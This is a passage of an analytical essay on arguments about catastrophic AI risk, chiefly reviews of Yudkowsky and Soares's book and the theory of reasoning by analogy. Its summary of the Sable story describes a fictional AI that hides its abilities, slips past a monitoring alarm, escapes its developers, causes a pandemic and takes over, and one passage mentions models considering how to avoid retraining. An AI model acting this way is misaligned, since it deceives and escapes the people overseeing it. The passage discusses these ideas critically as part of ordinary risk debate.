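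Yudkowsky and Soares make their argument by dividing history into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. Any alignment method has to be in place before that point and work after it, with no chance to test it under those conditions first. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and fix them. Developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it.

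In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison to dragons to answer the hope that slow progress would help. They argue that if you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly they grew up. Once mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. But their own comparison is also with imaginary beings, people whom engineers have made more intelligent over many generations, until they could easily defeat everyone else.

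The two comparisons rest on different assumptions. The dragons are unfriendly from birth, hide it, and act together, while the enhanced humans go through intermediate stages in which any trouble shows. So the disagreement is about whether a weak AI with bad aims would reveal them and whether a repair made at that stage would last, and neither comparison gives any evidence about that.

Yudkowsky and Soares state their view without the dragon parable in *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*. They claim to predict "endpoints, not pathways". They argue that at some point, however long it takes, some collection of AIs will be able to take the planet's resources, and that things will go badly unless part of that collection deeply cares about people. *Contra Collier on IABIED* adds a more useful comparison, with an asteroid detected so late that people have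 only one attempt to deflect it, even though lessons from earlier spacecraft would help. The comparison separates whether earlier work is relevant from whether a failure can be undone, two questions that the dragon parable conflates.

Collier replied that she objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of disaster unacceptably high. She did not think every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because doing so might require slow laboratory experiments as well as intelligence. She was also unconvinced by the later story of Sable, in which the "clever tricks" that contained weaker models stop working on a smarter one, and wrote that this "is a parable, not an argument."

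### What could count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues argue more broadly that the stories hide the book's premises and that nobody can test what is left. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, with its long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings and its allegories of uncertain meaning. They want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, so that it could turn out to be wrong. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

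The complaint about hidden premises is overstated. Changing Lanes reduced the book to a short chain of claims and identified the weakest one, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes an eight-point summary by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. Readers can find the premises, though Yudkowsky and Soares could have made them easier to find.

The complaint about testing is harder to answer. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay argued that many claims about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry that a future model could too. This must be partly right, since nobody can observe a superintelligence before one exists. But such reasoning is only as sound as its premises, and some of them are about how training works, which researchers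 can study in existing models.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from current models, but they treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of friendliness, because developers trained the models to seem friendly, and they give much more weight to the lapses. Barnett and colleagues think this standard would make anyone a suspect, since a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be generous or planning to poison everybody. Collier similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares include facts when these help their case and retreat to pure reason otherwise.

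Some of this unequal treatment is justified. Suppose a model with strange drives would fail a set of unusual tests 90 percent of the time, and a reliably kind one 30 percent of the time. A failure then triples the odds in favour of strange drives. But a pass must lower those odds, in this case to a seventh of what they were, because the chances of passing are 10 and 70 percent. Everyday politeness may be almost no evidence either way, because both models would show it. Passing the unusual tests would be strong evidence against strange drives, unless the model could recognise the tests, since a model with strange drives would then pass more often.

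The theory is testable if Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to lower their confidence when models behave well in strange situations. They write that people should look at how models behave there, but on the same page they write that "nice surface behavior" is all that current methods can really train for. Someone who held to that could explain away any good result, and Barnett and colleagues are right to the extent that Yudkowsky and Soares would do so.

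### A school play about road safety

Critics have been harder on how the parables are told than on the ideas behind them. Ball called them "Just So" stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and the like, and thought they had "the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". Biologists use "just-so story" as an insult for an evolutionary explanation that fits the known facts but can't be tested. Ball doesn't seem to have meant that, but the parable of the ape god could be criticized on those grounds.

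Transformer's review praised the comparisons with evolution. To show how the parables refer to themselves, it quotes one that begins by telling readers that "of course nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". The reviewer for Changing Lanes was annoyed by jokes elsewhere in the book, such as describing nuclear holocaust as "a bad day", and thought they would put off the politicians and officials Yudkowsky and Soares most need to convince.

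That review opens with a parable of its own. An adventurer finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel, and an old sage warns her that if she breaks the seals, everyone will die. She asks sensible questions, such as whether she could test the djinn with small requests first and whether it must have desires at all. The sage interrupts her, repeats that the outcome is certain, and adds that everyone would have a really bad day. The parody works because the adventurer is intelligent. Ball noticed that the sceptics in the book's own stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly, whereas Bostrom's sparrows had a practical reason for ignoring Scronkfinkle.

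Others thought the book worked for newcomers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credited Soares with helping to turn Yudkowsky's "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity" into something a popular audience could read. Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it to general readers, although they were much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die. Collier herself found the book less coherent than what Yudkowsky had written almost twenty years earlier, and advised anyone who wanted the real argument to read his old blog posts instead.

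## What does the Sable story add to their case?

Each parable in the book makes one point. Part II (chapters 7 to 9) is a single story in which an AI called Sable develops goals its makers never intended and ends up killing everyone. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to supply details they could leave out of the parables, such as what kind of machine Sable is, who was watching it, and why they failed to stop it.

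### One night at Galvanic

A company called Galvanic has trained Sable with several new techniques. AI in Context's notes to a 40-minute video of the story, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list how Sable differs from the chatbots of 2025. It has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English, and performs better the more chips it runs on, as if 200,000 brains shared everything they learned.

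Galvanic leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight about a set of mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Sable thinks over a trillion units of thought that night, and that a person thinking one word for each would need fourteen thousand years. They rounded down, since a hundred units a second on each of 200,000 chips comes to about 1.15 trillion in sixteen hours. At their rate of 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, a person would need more than 16,000 years to think that many words.

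During the night Sable realises that it wants new skills and that Galvanic's restrictions are in its way. Galvanic has tested its safeguards on earlier models, but Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language, and an alarm fails to go off. By the end Sable has solved a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof would draw more attention than it wants.

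Copies of Sable then escape Galvanic's control and gain power in several ways. Sable causes a pandemic, and people turn to AI for a cure, which makes them depend on it even more. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent only once it controls the planet. It then uses the Earth for its own purposes, and nobody survives.

### Predicting the winner

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the particular events in the Sable story to happen and are confident only about the outcome. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion site, they write that a few plausible-looking choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely.

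They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. You would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict all its moves, but even a beginner can predict that it will win. The comparison is a good answer to readers who refuse to worry until somebody tells them exactly how an AI would defeat humanity.

People trust Stockfish to win at chess because it has beaten so many of them, and because both sides start with the same pieces. A club player who began several pieces ahead could beat it. Humanity would begin a contest with Sable far ahead in everything except intelligence, since people run the power stations, factories and armies. The chess comparison doesn't show that intelligence would make up for that lead, but the story suggests ways it might. This is probably the story's most useful contribution to the argument.

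Yudkowsky and Soares also made things hard for Sable on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9. They consider this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. They cite a real headline, about xAI winning a US defence contract while its chatbot was calling itself Hitler, and doubt that readers would have accepted it in a story.

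In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a survey of reviews, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a real Sable would not need a pandemic to gain power, because people would probably put it in charge themselves. If so, the story makes gaining power harder for Sable than it would be in reality, and Sable still succeeds. But Yudkowsky and Soares choose the moves for both Sable and Galvanic, unlike a chess player facing Stockfish, who chooses only one side's. They also decide when the alarm fails, so Sable's victory is no evidence that real alarms would fail.

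### Too dramatic?

Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, thought the book sometimes read like a thriller. He found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that his gut told him such scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but that he couldn't be sure. Neither man could find a step in the scenario that would not work.

The blogger Scott Alexander found the Sable story unnecessarily dramatic. He preferred the version in *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped write in which people also lose control of AI. Some of the drama comes from the Sable story's purpose, which is to show an AI taking power from people who have not offered it. In *AI 2027*, people willingly hand over much of their power because they are racing China.

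Even *AI 2027* is unrealistically smooth, according to *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute. This problem may affect every story of this kind. Adding a few strange events would make the story more like real life in general but less likely in detail, because those particular events probably wouldn't happen. Surprises can also delay things more than they speed them up, so the single most likely story had people losing control at the end of 2027, while the midpoint of all the possible stories fell around 2030 or 2031.

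Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, found it easy to believe that a superintelligence could win because she has young children. They are astonished that she can work out what happened to the superglue from a puddle on the floor and the residue on a five-year-old's hands. She thinks human plans to trick or imprison a superintelligence resemble a cookie raid by a crowd of five-year-olds, and she doubts that people would carry out even a brilliant plan properly. Her example is better than the chess program in one way, because children don't know which clues will give them away. But a parent is bigger than the children, owns the house and has the car keys, while Sable starts with no such advantages.

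Piper thought the book left open the separate question of whether anyone could build a superintelligence that answers questions and cures diseases without having long-term goals of its own. The story can't settle this, since Sable has such goals before the first night ends.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story strings together one improbable event after another. Mowshowitz answers that Sable doesn't need every step to succeed, because it tries several plans at once and keeps others in reserve. That fairly describes Sable once it is free, but on the first night it has no plans in reserve, and a single alarm could have stopped it.

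### Does Sable need a fast takeoff?

Collier made the most detailed objection to that night. She thinks the story depends on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick, researchers can learn from weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one, so Collier thinks they will have more than the single attempt at alignment that Yudkowsky and Soares allow. She adds that AI has improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but by 2025 it had spent years there.

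Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, his colleague Max Harms points out that Sable can't improve itself very much until it already controls the planet. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares planned the story this way to show that the argument works without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in the book that they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act.

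In the comments on that reply, Collier admitted she had put her objection too strongly. She still thought the story needed a "pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems, because Sable wakes up overnight with a new desire to escape and a new ability to do it. Another commenter answered that the desire isn't new, since the book says models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. He compared Sable's new techniques to the advances that separated GPT-5 from GPT-4. AI in Context left most of the new techniques out of its video, where Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The video's makers thought more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

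Collier's best reply was that Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim both that Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models and that studying those models wouldn't help people contain it.

The book's answer to this doesn't require a leap. Companies once trained models in English to refuse certain requests, and in 2024 users found that the refusals worked less well in Portuguese. Another commenter imagined a model with a humourless overseer. When the model learns sarcasm, the overseer no longer understands what it means, although the model may be hardly any cleverer than before. So a safeguard can fail after a small change, and Sable's alarm could too.

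But a company that discovers the problem with Portuguese can fix it. The important step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is from a failure that people can repair to one that they can't. If progress is gradual, some model will still be the first able to take over, but the one before it will be almost as strong. If that earlier model tries to escape and fails, its developers will have a very good idea of what the next one might do.

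That warning comes only if the weaker model tries. Harms suggests that an AI too weak to take over may not scheme at all, since it would gain nothing by scheming, and that the first dangerous model might then be the first to scheme seriously. He adds that it might not be, and that this is hard to predict. His suggestion lets Yudkowsky and Soares make their case without assuming a fast takeoff, but they then have to rely on another uncertain claim. It is hard to see how they can be nearly certain of the conclusion.

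The dispute also affects what governments should do. Piper thought that if a company could accidentally create superintelligence overnight, the world couldn't safely wait for proof of the danger. She also thought this possibility was the weakest part of the book's argument.

### What AI could not do in 2025

Some of what reviewers wrote about AI's limits in 2025 is already out of date. Collier mentioned in passing that AIs struggled to carry out long-term plans, and Piper wrote that AI agents were not good at acting independently in the world. The evaluator METR has since found that models can often complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, up from about one hour in early 2025. These results don't show that a model could do what Sable does, because a plan to take over the world would take far longer and people would try to stop it. But they do make Sable's long night of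 unsupervised work seem much more plausible.

In the story, Sable's hidden ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis is a sign that it is much more powerful than Galvanic realises. Real models have become better at mathematics over several years, largely in public, and they haven't taken over the world. Piper had guessed that the companies' projects would lead to AIs that were superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general, and so far the record fits her guess better than it fits the story.

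Sable also has no serious rival. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this on the companion site as partly realistic. But in late 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly equal in capability, though one company could be further ahead with an unreleased model.

The recent record doesn't clearly favour either side on fast takeoff. Progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has taken years rather than a single night, but it has been very quick compared with most technologies. As Harms had pointed out, steady progress need not be slow. *AI 2027* projects an intelligence explosion by extending a trend it treats as predictable.

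### Sable and the Omegas

The stories of Sable and the Omegas both end with one power controlling the whole world. In Tegmark's prelude, people take over with the help of an obedient AI, while at Galvanic the AI itself takes over from people who think it is doing mathematics. Readers worried about the Omegas might feel safer if that group's AI had refused to help, but everyone at Galvanic would have been saved if Sable had obeyed.

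Blame is also harder to assign in the Sable story. The Omegas lie to the public and bribe officials, while Galvanic takes precautions and wants nothing worse than a successful product. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they made the company careful so that readers wouldn't put Sable's success down to cynicism about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse, and think those matter most because three responsible companies can't stop a fourth from building superintelligence. On this view, the race between companies and the governments that allow it are mainly to blame. But readers see little of that race, since no rival's AI does anything important in the story.

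A reader could imagine stopping the Omegas at many points. One of the team could have talked to a journalist, or voters could have asked who owned all those companies. Once Sable's night has begun, ordinary people can do nothing, and Galvanic's engineers don't know that they need to act. The book considers what would happen if the engineers noticed. They might abort the run, but a company with fewer safeguards would go ahead. A government might choose caution, but foreign spies could steal a copy of Sable and give it to someone more reckless.

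The remaining option is to stop everybody beforehand, and the final part of the book calls for a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky has sounded less hopeful in the past. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post from April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem and announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity".

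Under the book's proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sable runs on 200,000 chips, which is 25,000 times the limit. A much looser limit would therefore have prevented the disaster in the story, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for setting it so low. The most likely argument is that better algorithms will eventually let a small number of chips do what Sable needed 200,000 for.

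The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* disagrees that a ban is the main hope. Its author expects many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, and thinks most effort should go into using them. A reader who shares that view would ask what Sable did while it was running on 2,000 chips, before anyone gave it 200,000.

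## When is an analogy an argument?

A story can contain an argument, although Collier complained that part of the Sable story was a parable and not an argument, and Barnett and colleagues found much of what they were answering closer to an extended metaphor. Most of the tales in these books rest on an analogy, and scientists and judges reason by analogy all the time. Some of the books' analogies support their conclusions, and readers can usually check which ones.

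In the standard form of an argument by analogy, the source has features A and B, and the target also has A, so the target probably has B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, such premises never guarantee the conclusion, and the support they give it varies enormously. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was a good painkiller.

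### Swans, line segments and life on Mars

Reid's analogy had at least as many similarities as Schaumann's, so counting them can't explain why one argument was so much better. John Stuart Mill nevertheless proposed something like a count. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90 percent chance that they will agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say what counts as one property, and that whoever lists the properties usually wants a particular answer, so the presentation of an analogy is "always partisan".

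Some similarities are also worthless as grounds for an argument. If one swan is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, then the first is the same colour as the third. The same logic holds for line segments of the same length. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of equal length do too.

A closer likeness can even make an analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so life is more likely to have existed on the ancient planet than to exist there now.

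The philosopher Paul Bartha requires a clear connection between A and B in the source, such as a causal one, and some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. The argument fails if a known difference removes something the connection needs. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction partly by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. The amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, but physicists discovered that the amount of heat does not, which removed one of the grounds for the comparison.

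Even an analogy that passes these tests may support only a modest conclusion. Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals, and wrote in a letter that this made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". That was enough, because he wanted only to justify trying the hypothesis on a large number of facts. A claim worth investigating has to be more than possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. Superintelligence is plainly an area we don't yet understand well enough for stronger kinds of argument than analogy, and Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, says that people typically turn to analogies in such areas.

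### Testing the sparrows

Bostrom's fable is awkward to put into the standard form because it stops before anything happens to the flock, so readers have to supply B themselves. Presumably B is that the owl grows up and eats the sparrows. A is that the sparrows bring home a creature much stronger than they are without knowing how to control it. The conclusion is that people who do the same with a superintelligence will come to a similar end.

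In the fable, the owl's appetite connects A and B. Nobody expects an AI to eat people, so this connection does not carry over. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would supply another connection, but he argues for it later in the book, and nothing about owls supports it.

As a prediction, the fable shows only that disaster is logically possible, because there is no contradiction in a helper being useful, powerful and fatal to the people who wanted it. It gives no reason to think that disaster is likely.

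Scronkfinkle's advice to learn taming first is a stronger argument because it depends not on what owls eat but on the risk that a grown owl will be dangerous, the flock's inability to overpower it, and the long time taming takes. Anyone who believes the same about superintelligence has a good reason to follow the advice. Unlike the sparrows, developers can practise on weaker models and have some influence over a model's goals, which makes the advice less urgent, but it still applies. The fable works as an argument about what to do first, addressed to people who already think there is a danger.

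### Testing the gorillas

Russell's gorillas have the advantage of being real. The philosopher Mary Hesse liked to set out analogies in columns, and this one would look roughly as follows:

| | Gorillas and humans | Humans and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Humans are better at getting what they want | The AI would be better at getting what it wants |
| Likeness | Humans have aims of their own | The AI might have aims of its own |
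| Difference | Gorillas had no part in designing humans | People design and train the AI |
| Conclusion | The survival of gorillas depends on humans | The survival of humans would depend on the AI |

The connection between human abilities and the harm to gorillas is strong. People harmed gorillas mostly without setting out to, by clearing forests for farms and mines. They could do this because they could plan, make tools and work together in large numbers. Much the same has happened to many other species, so the argument doesn't rest on gorillas alone.

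There is also some reason to expect the connection to hold for AI. A machine better than people at planning, persuading and inventing could plausibly gain the same sort of power over them. But it would need some way of acting in the world, and humans took a very long time to get from their first advantages to building bulldozers.

The difference in the third row is the most serious, because the history of gorillas contains no evidence about whether people can give an AI the aims they intend.

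The gorilla comparison suggests that people could end up depending on the goodwill of a machine. It makes this plausible enough to deserve serious work, but it doesn't make it likely. It also doesn't show that people would die, since gorillas are still alive and people pay rangers to guard them. Russell doesn't claim more for the comparison.

### What would make the gorillas decisive?

Russell had worked on the logic of analogy long before he wrote about gorillas. In the 1980s he and T. R. Davies described a case in which an analogy amounts to a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with used cars. Suppose a buyer knows that a car's value depends entirely on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all of these and the first is worth $8,000, the second must be too. Davies and Russell called the buyer's background knowledge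 a determination rule.

For the gorilla analogy, the rule would have to be that relative intelligence alone determines which of two species has power over the other. Given that rule, the example of gorillas and humans shows that the more intelligent species has the power, and the conclusion about superintelligence follows with certainty. But a critic who thinks it also matters who designed whom would reject the rule because it omits a relevant factor, as a list for used cars would if it left out mileage. Justifying a determination rule is generally at least as hard as justifying the analogy it is meant to support.

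If someone established that a more intelligent species always ends up in control, that law would apply to AI directly, and the comparison with gorillas would be unnecessary. Aristotle's example of this pattern is the argument that war with the Thebans would be an evil for the Athenians because war between neighbours always is. Once listeners accept the general claim, they no longer need the earlier war that suggested it.

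It is also slightly puzzling that the gorilla analogy should change anybody's mind about AI, since readers knew what people had done to gorillas before they opened Russell's book. On the Bayesian view, which treats beliefs as probabilities, a belief should change when new evidence arrives, and the analogy offers none. One solution is that an analogy helps to set the starting probability by showing that a new idea is serious enough to be worth testing. The analogy is then, again, the beginning of an inquiry.

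Some analogies do yield new evidence. Physicists can't experiment on a black hole, but they have built laboratory systems, known as "dumb holes", whose equations match their models of black holes. If physicists observe the equivalent of the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted in these systems, some philosophers would count that as evidence about real black holes. Others reply that nobody knows whether the models describe real black holes.

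Experiments on today's AI models have a somewhat similar limitation, because how much they reveal about superintelligence depends on whether it will learn in the same way as current models, which is still uncertain. But when researchers tested whether versions of o3 sided with their graders, the answer could have been yes or no, whereas Bostrom decided everything that happens to his sparrows.

### Why not a golden retriever?

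Barnett (2024) made a more general complaint in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, nearly two years before he and his colleagues criticised Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed ten comparisons from discussions of AI risk, including Russell's aliens, Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus, and an octopus whose behaviour people must predict from its ancestor, a sea snail. He accepted that many of them could be useful, but thought they established "almost nothing of importance" about how real AIs work.

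Barnett says people use analogies in three ways: to explain an unfamiliar concept, to create a mental picture, and to give an example from a class of similar cases, from which one could estimate how often something happens. He doesn't object to the first two as long as nobody mistakes them for arguments. The third can be an argument, but he considers it weak until someone has looked for all the relevant cases instead of picking those whose outcomes suit the argument.

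Barnett's best example of picking an analogy to suit a thesis comes from a podcast interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She repeated a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, in which the animal may be cute and charming but is fundamentally alien, and could tear your face off when it grows up, however well you raise it. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid", and suspected that a retriever would have undermined her thesis.

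A little arithmetic shows how much this sort of selection matters. Suppose there are ten equally fair comparisons for AI, and a reader wonders whether such cases usually end badly, say 90 percent of the time, or seldom do, say 10 percent. If the reader picks one case at random and it ended badly, that favours the gloomier view by nine to one. Now suppose that an advocate searches all ten and reports a single bad ending. If bad endings are common, the advocate is practically certain to find one. If they are rare, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding at least one is still

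1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

The advocate's report therefore favours the gloomier view by only about three to two.

Selecting examples does no harm, however, when they answer a claim that something always works. In a reply to Barnett below the essay, Chris Leong pointed out that many people compare AIs to children and assume that treating AIs well will make them moral. One chimpanzee that was raised kindly and attacked its owner is enough to refute the idea that a good upbringing always succeeds, no matter how many retrievers are gentle. Barnett agreed that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is logically possible, but he asked for evidence that AIs in particular would be misaligned.

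Dogs are gentle partly because people have bred them for it over thousands of years, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. So it makes sense to ask whether training an AI is more like raising an animal or breeding one. But neither animal is more intelligent than its owner, so both analogies leave out the feature of superintelligence that worries people most.

Barnett made the same charge about the comparison with evolution, asking why nobody preferred to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime. He also thought people worried about AI were far stricter with comparisons they disliked. Cotra rejected the comparison of AI to Google Maps because engineers wrote Google Maps by hand, and nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett agreed with her and asked for the same rigour about comparisons involving chimpanzees.

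Barnett's other main complaint was that, whatever the speaker intends, an analogy usually leaves the audience with a detailed but false picture of how AI will behave. Someone who hears AI compared to aliens may imagine beings that arrive from elsewhere, share no history with humanity and understand none of its ideas. None of this is true of a system that people trained on their own writing. The worry is reasonable, but he supported it with examples of what speakers had said and did not measure what listeners came to believe.

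### Reasoning by analogy with extra steps

One answer to Barnett is that an analogy can make a single precise point without implying any wider resemblance. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Water in a pipe and current in a wire obey equations of the same form, so an engineer can use either to understand the other, even though a cut wire does not leak. By this standard, a critic of the sparrow fable has to find a difference between the fable and AI that affects Bostrom's point, not just any difference.

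This is a good rule for judging an analogy, but it doesn't solve the problem of the false details. Gentner adds that analogies invite people to carry further conclusions from one case to the other, which is why they are useful for learning about something new. An engineer can use the equations to see where to stop, but readers of a fable have no such guide unless the author says which features count. Bostrom leaves his readers to work that out.

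Barnett described the future he expected, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill roles that people have shaped for them and provide friendship to hundreds of millions. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. David Manheim replied that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" rather than a real alternative, and that it rested on intuitions Barnett had not spelled out. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee at least makes the comparison openly, so others can attack it.

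Barnett had warned readers that his description was a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. Still, Manheim has a point, since "born" suggests a child, and people expect children to grow up sharing much of their parents' culture. Anyone making a forecast has to assume that the future will resemble something already known.

Some resemblances are still better than others. Barnett was extrapolating from language models, and developers may well keep using the methods that built them, whereas the process that produces a chimpanzee plays no part in building an AI. His forecast can also be checked over time, and so far the use of AI has spread roughly as he expected. But he was describing systems that match or slightly exceed human intelligence, and a trend that holds up to that level might not continue far beyond it.

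Leong thought giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because few people can follow a purely abstract argument. He suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain why theirs is better, or where between the two they think AI lies. By that standard, he thought the chimpanzee interview went rather well, because Cotra and her interviewer, Wiblin, also discussed AI as a tool like Google Maps.

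Barnett objected that well-informed optimists such as Hanson don't think of AI as being like Google Maps, and that the comparison had served mainly to make the other side look foolish. The exchange shows a weakness in Leong's proposal, because an author who chooses both analogies can choose a weak rival. Pairing would work better if the rival came from someone who disagreed. In Russell's case, a critic might offer domestic dogs, which people bred from dangerous ancestors to be tame. Russell could then point out the difference that matters, which is that the breeders were always cleverer than the dogs.

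Barnett still uses analogies. When he and his colleagues answered Yudkowsky and Soares, they used analogies involving moneylending, Microsoft and genetically enhanced humans. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because he had asked for arguments that don't depend on analogies, not for a complete ban on them.

### Fifty-five things that AI is like

The choice of analogy can affect laws as well as beliefs. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, collected 55 analogies and other ways of framing AI, and noted what each emphasises to policymakers. If they see AI as a product, the obvious response is product safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. If they see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they will think about arms races and proliferation. Calling AI a black box draws attention to how little anyone understands it, but can also distract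 from the human decisions behind it.

Several of Maas's examples come from disputes in which much depends on the comparison. American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court treats a chatbot like a search engine, the company that runs it may get some of that protection. If the court decides the chatbot creates new content, the company could be liable for every false statement the chatbot makes about someone. In copyright cases, artists have described image generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the generators say the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

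Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. The American military spent more than a decade treating the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas links this framing to the military's larger role in cybersecurity and to the creation of US Cyber Command.

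Bartha's tests are useful in these disputes too. Some researchers argue that developers should publish AI systems that could be misused, because publishing the flaws in ordinary software has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. With software, defenders benefit because someone can fix a flaw once it is public. But if an AI system makes it easy to deceive people on a large scale, there may be no quick way to protect them, so the connection between publishing a flaw and fixing it could well be missing.

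Maas writes that in some sense an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a label such as "frontier model", which mainly suggests an attitude. But an analogy can be wrong when somebody uses it to predict what will happen. If policymakers publish a dangerous system because an analogy led them to expect that defenders would benefit, and defenders don't, the analogy has misled them.

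It is less clear how strongly a metaphor can steer people. Maas cites a 2011 study in which participants read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were more inclined to recommend tougher law enforcement, while the "virus" group put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Yet most people in both groups favoured law enforcement.

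Maas wants policymakers to ask what a comparison emphasizes, what it hides and which others they could have used, instead of looking for one correct metaphor. His entry on animals shows why the answers depend on the policy question at hand. Russell and Cotra use animals to warn that AI could be dangerous, but in Maas's survey the comparison mainly concerns legal responsibility and protection from abuse. A court deciding who should pay when a robot injures a passer-by could sensibly start from the rules for dogs and their owners, but those rules would be little help with a machine that was cleverer than its owner.

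## Do detailed stories make a risk seem likelier than it is?

The stories of Sable and the Omegas raise a problem that short fables mostly avoid. Each event a writer adds to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. Yet readers may find the longer version easier to believe, and psychologists have good evidence that people make this mistake.

### Linda, a die and the invasion of Poland

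Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option won 85 percent of the votes. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

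P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. Feminism suits her, so mentioning it makes the unlikely bank job easier to accept.

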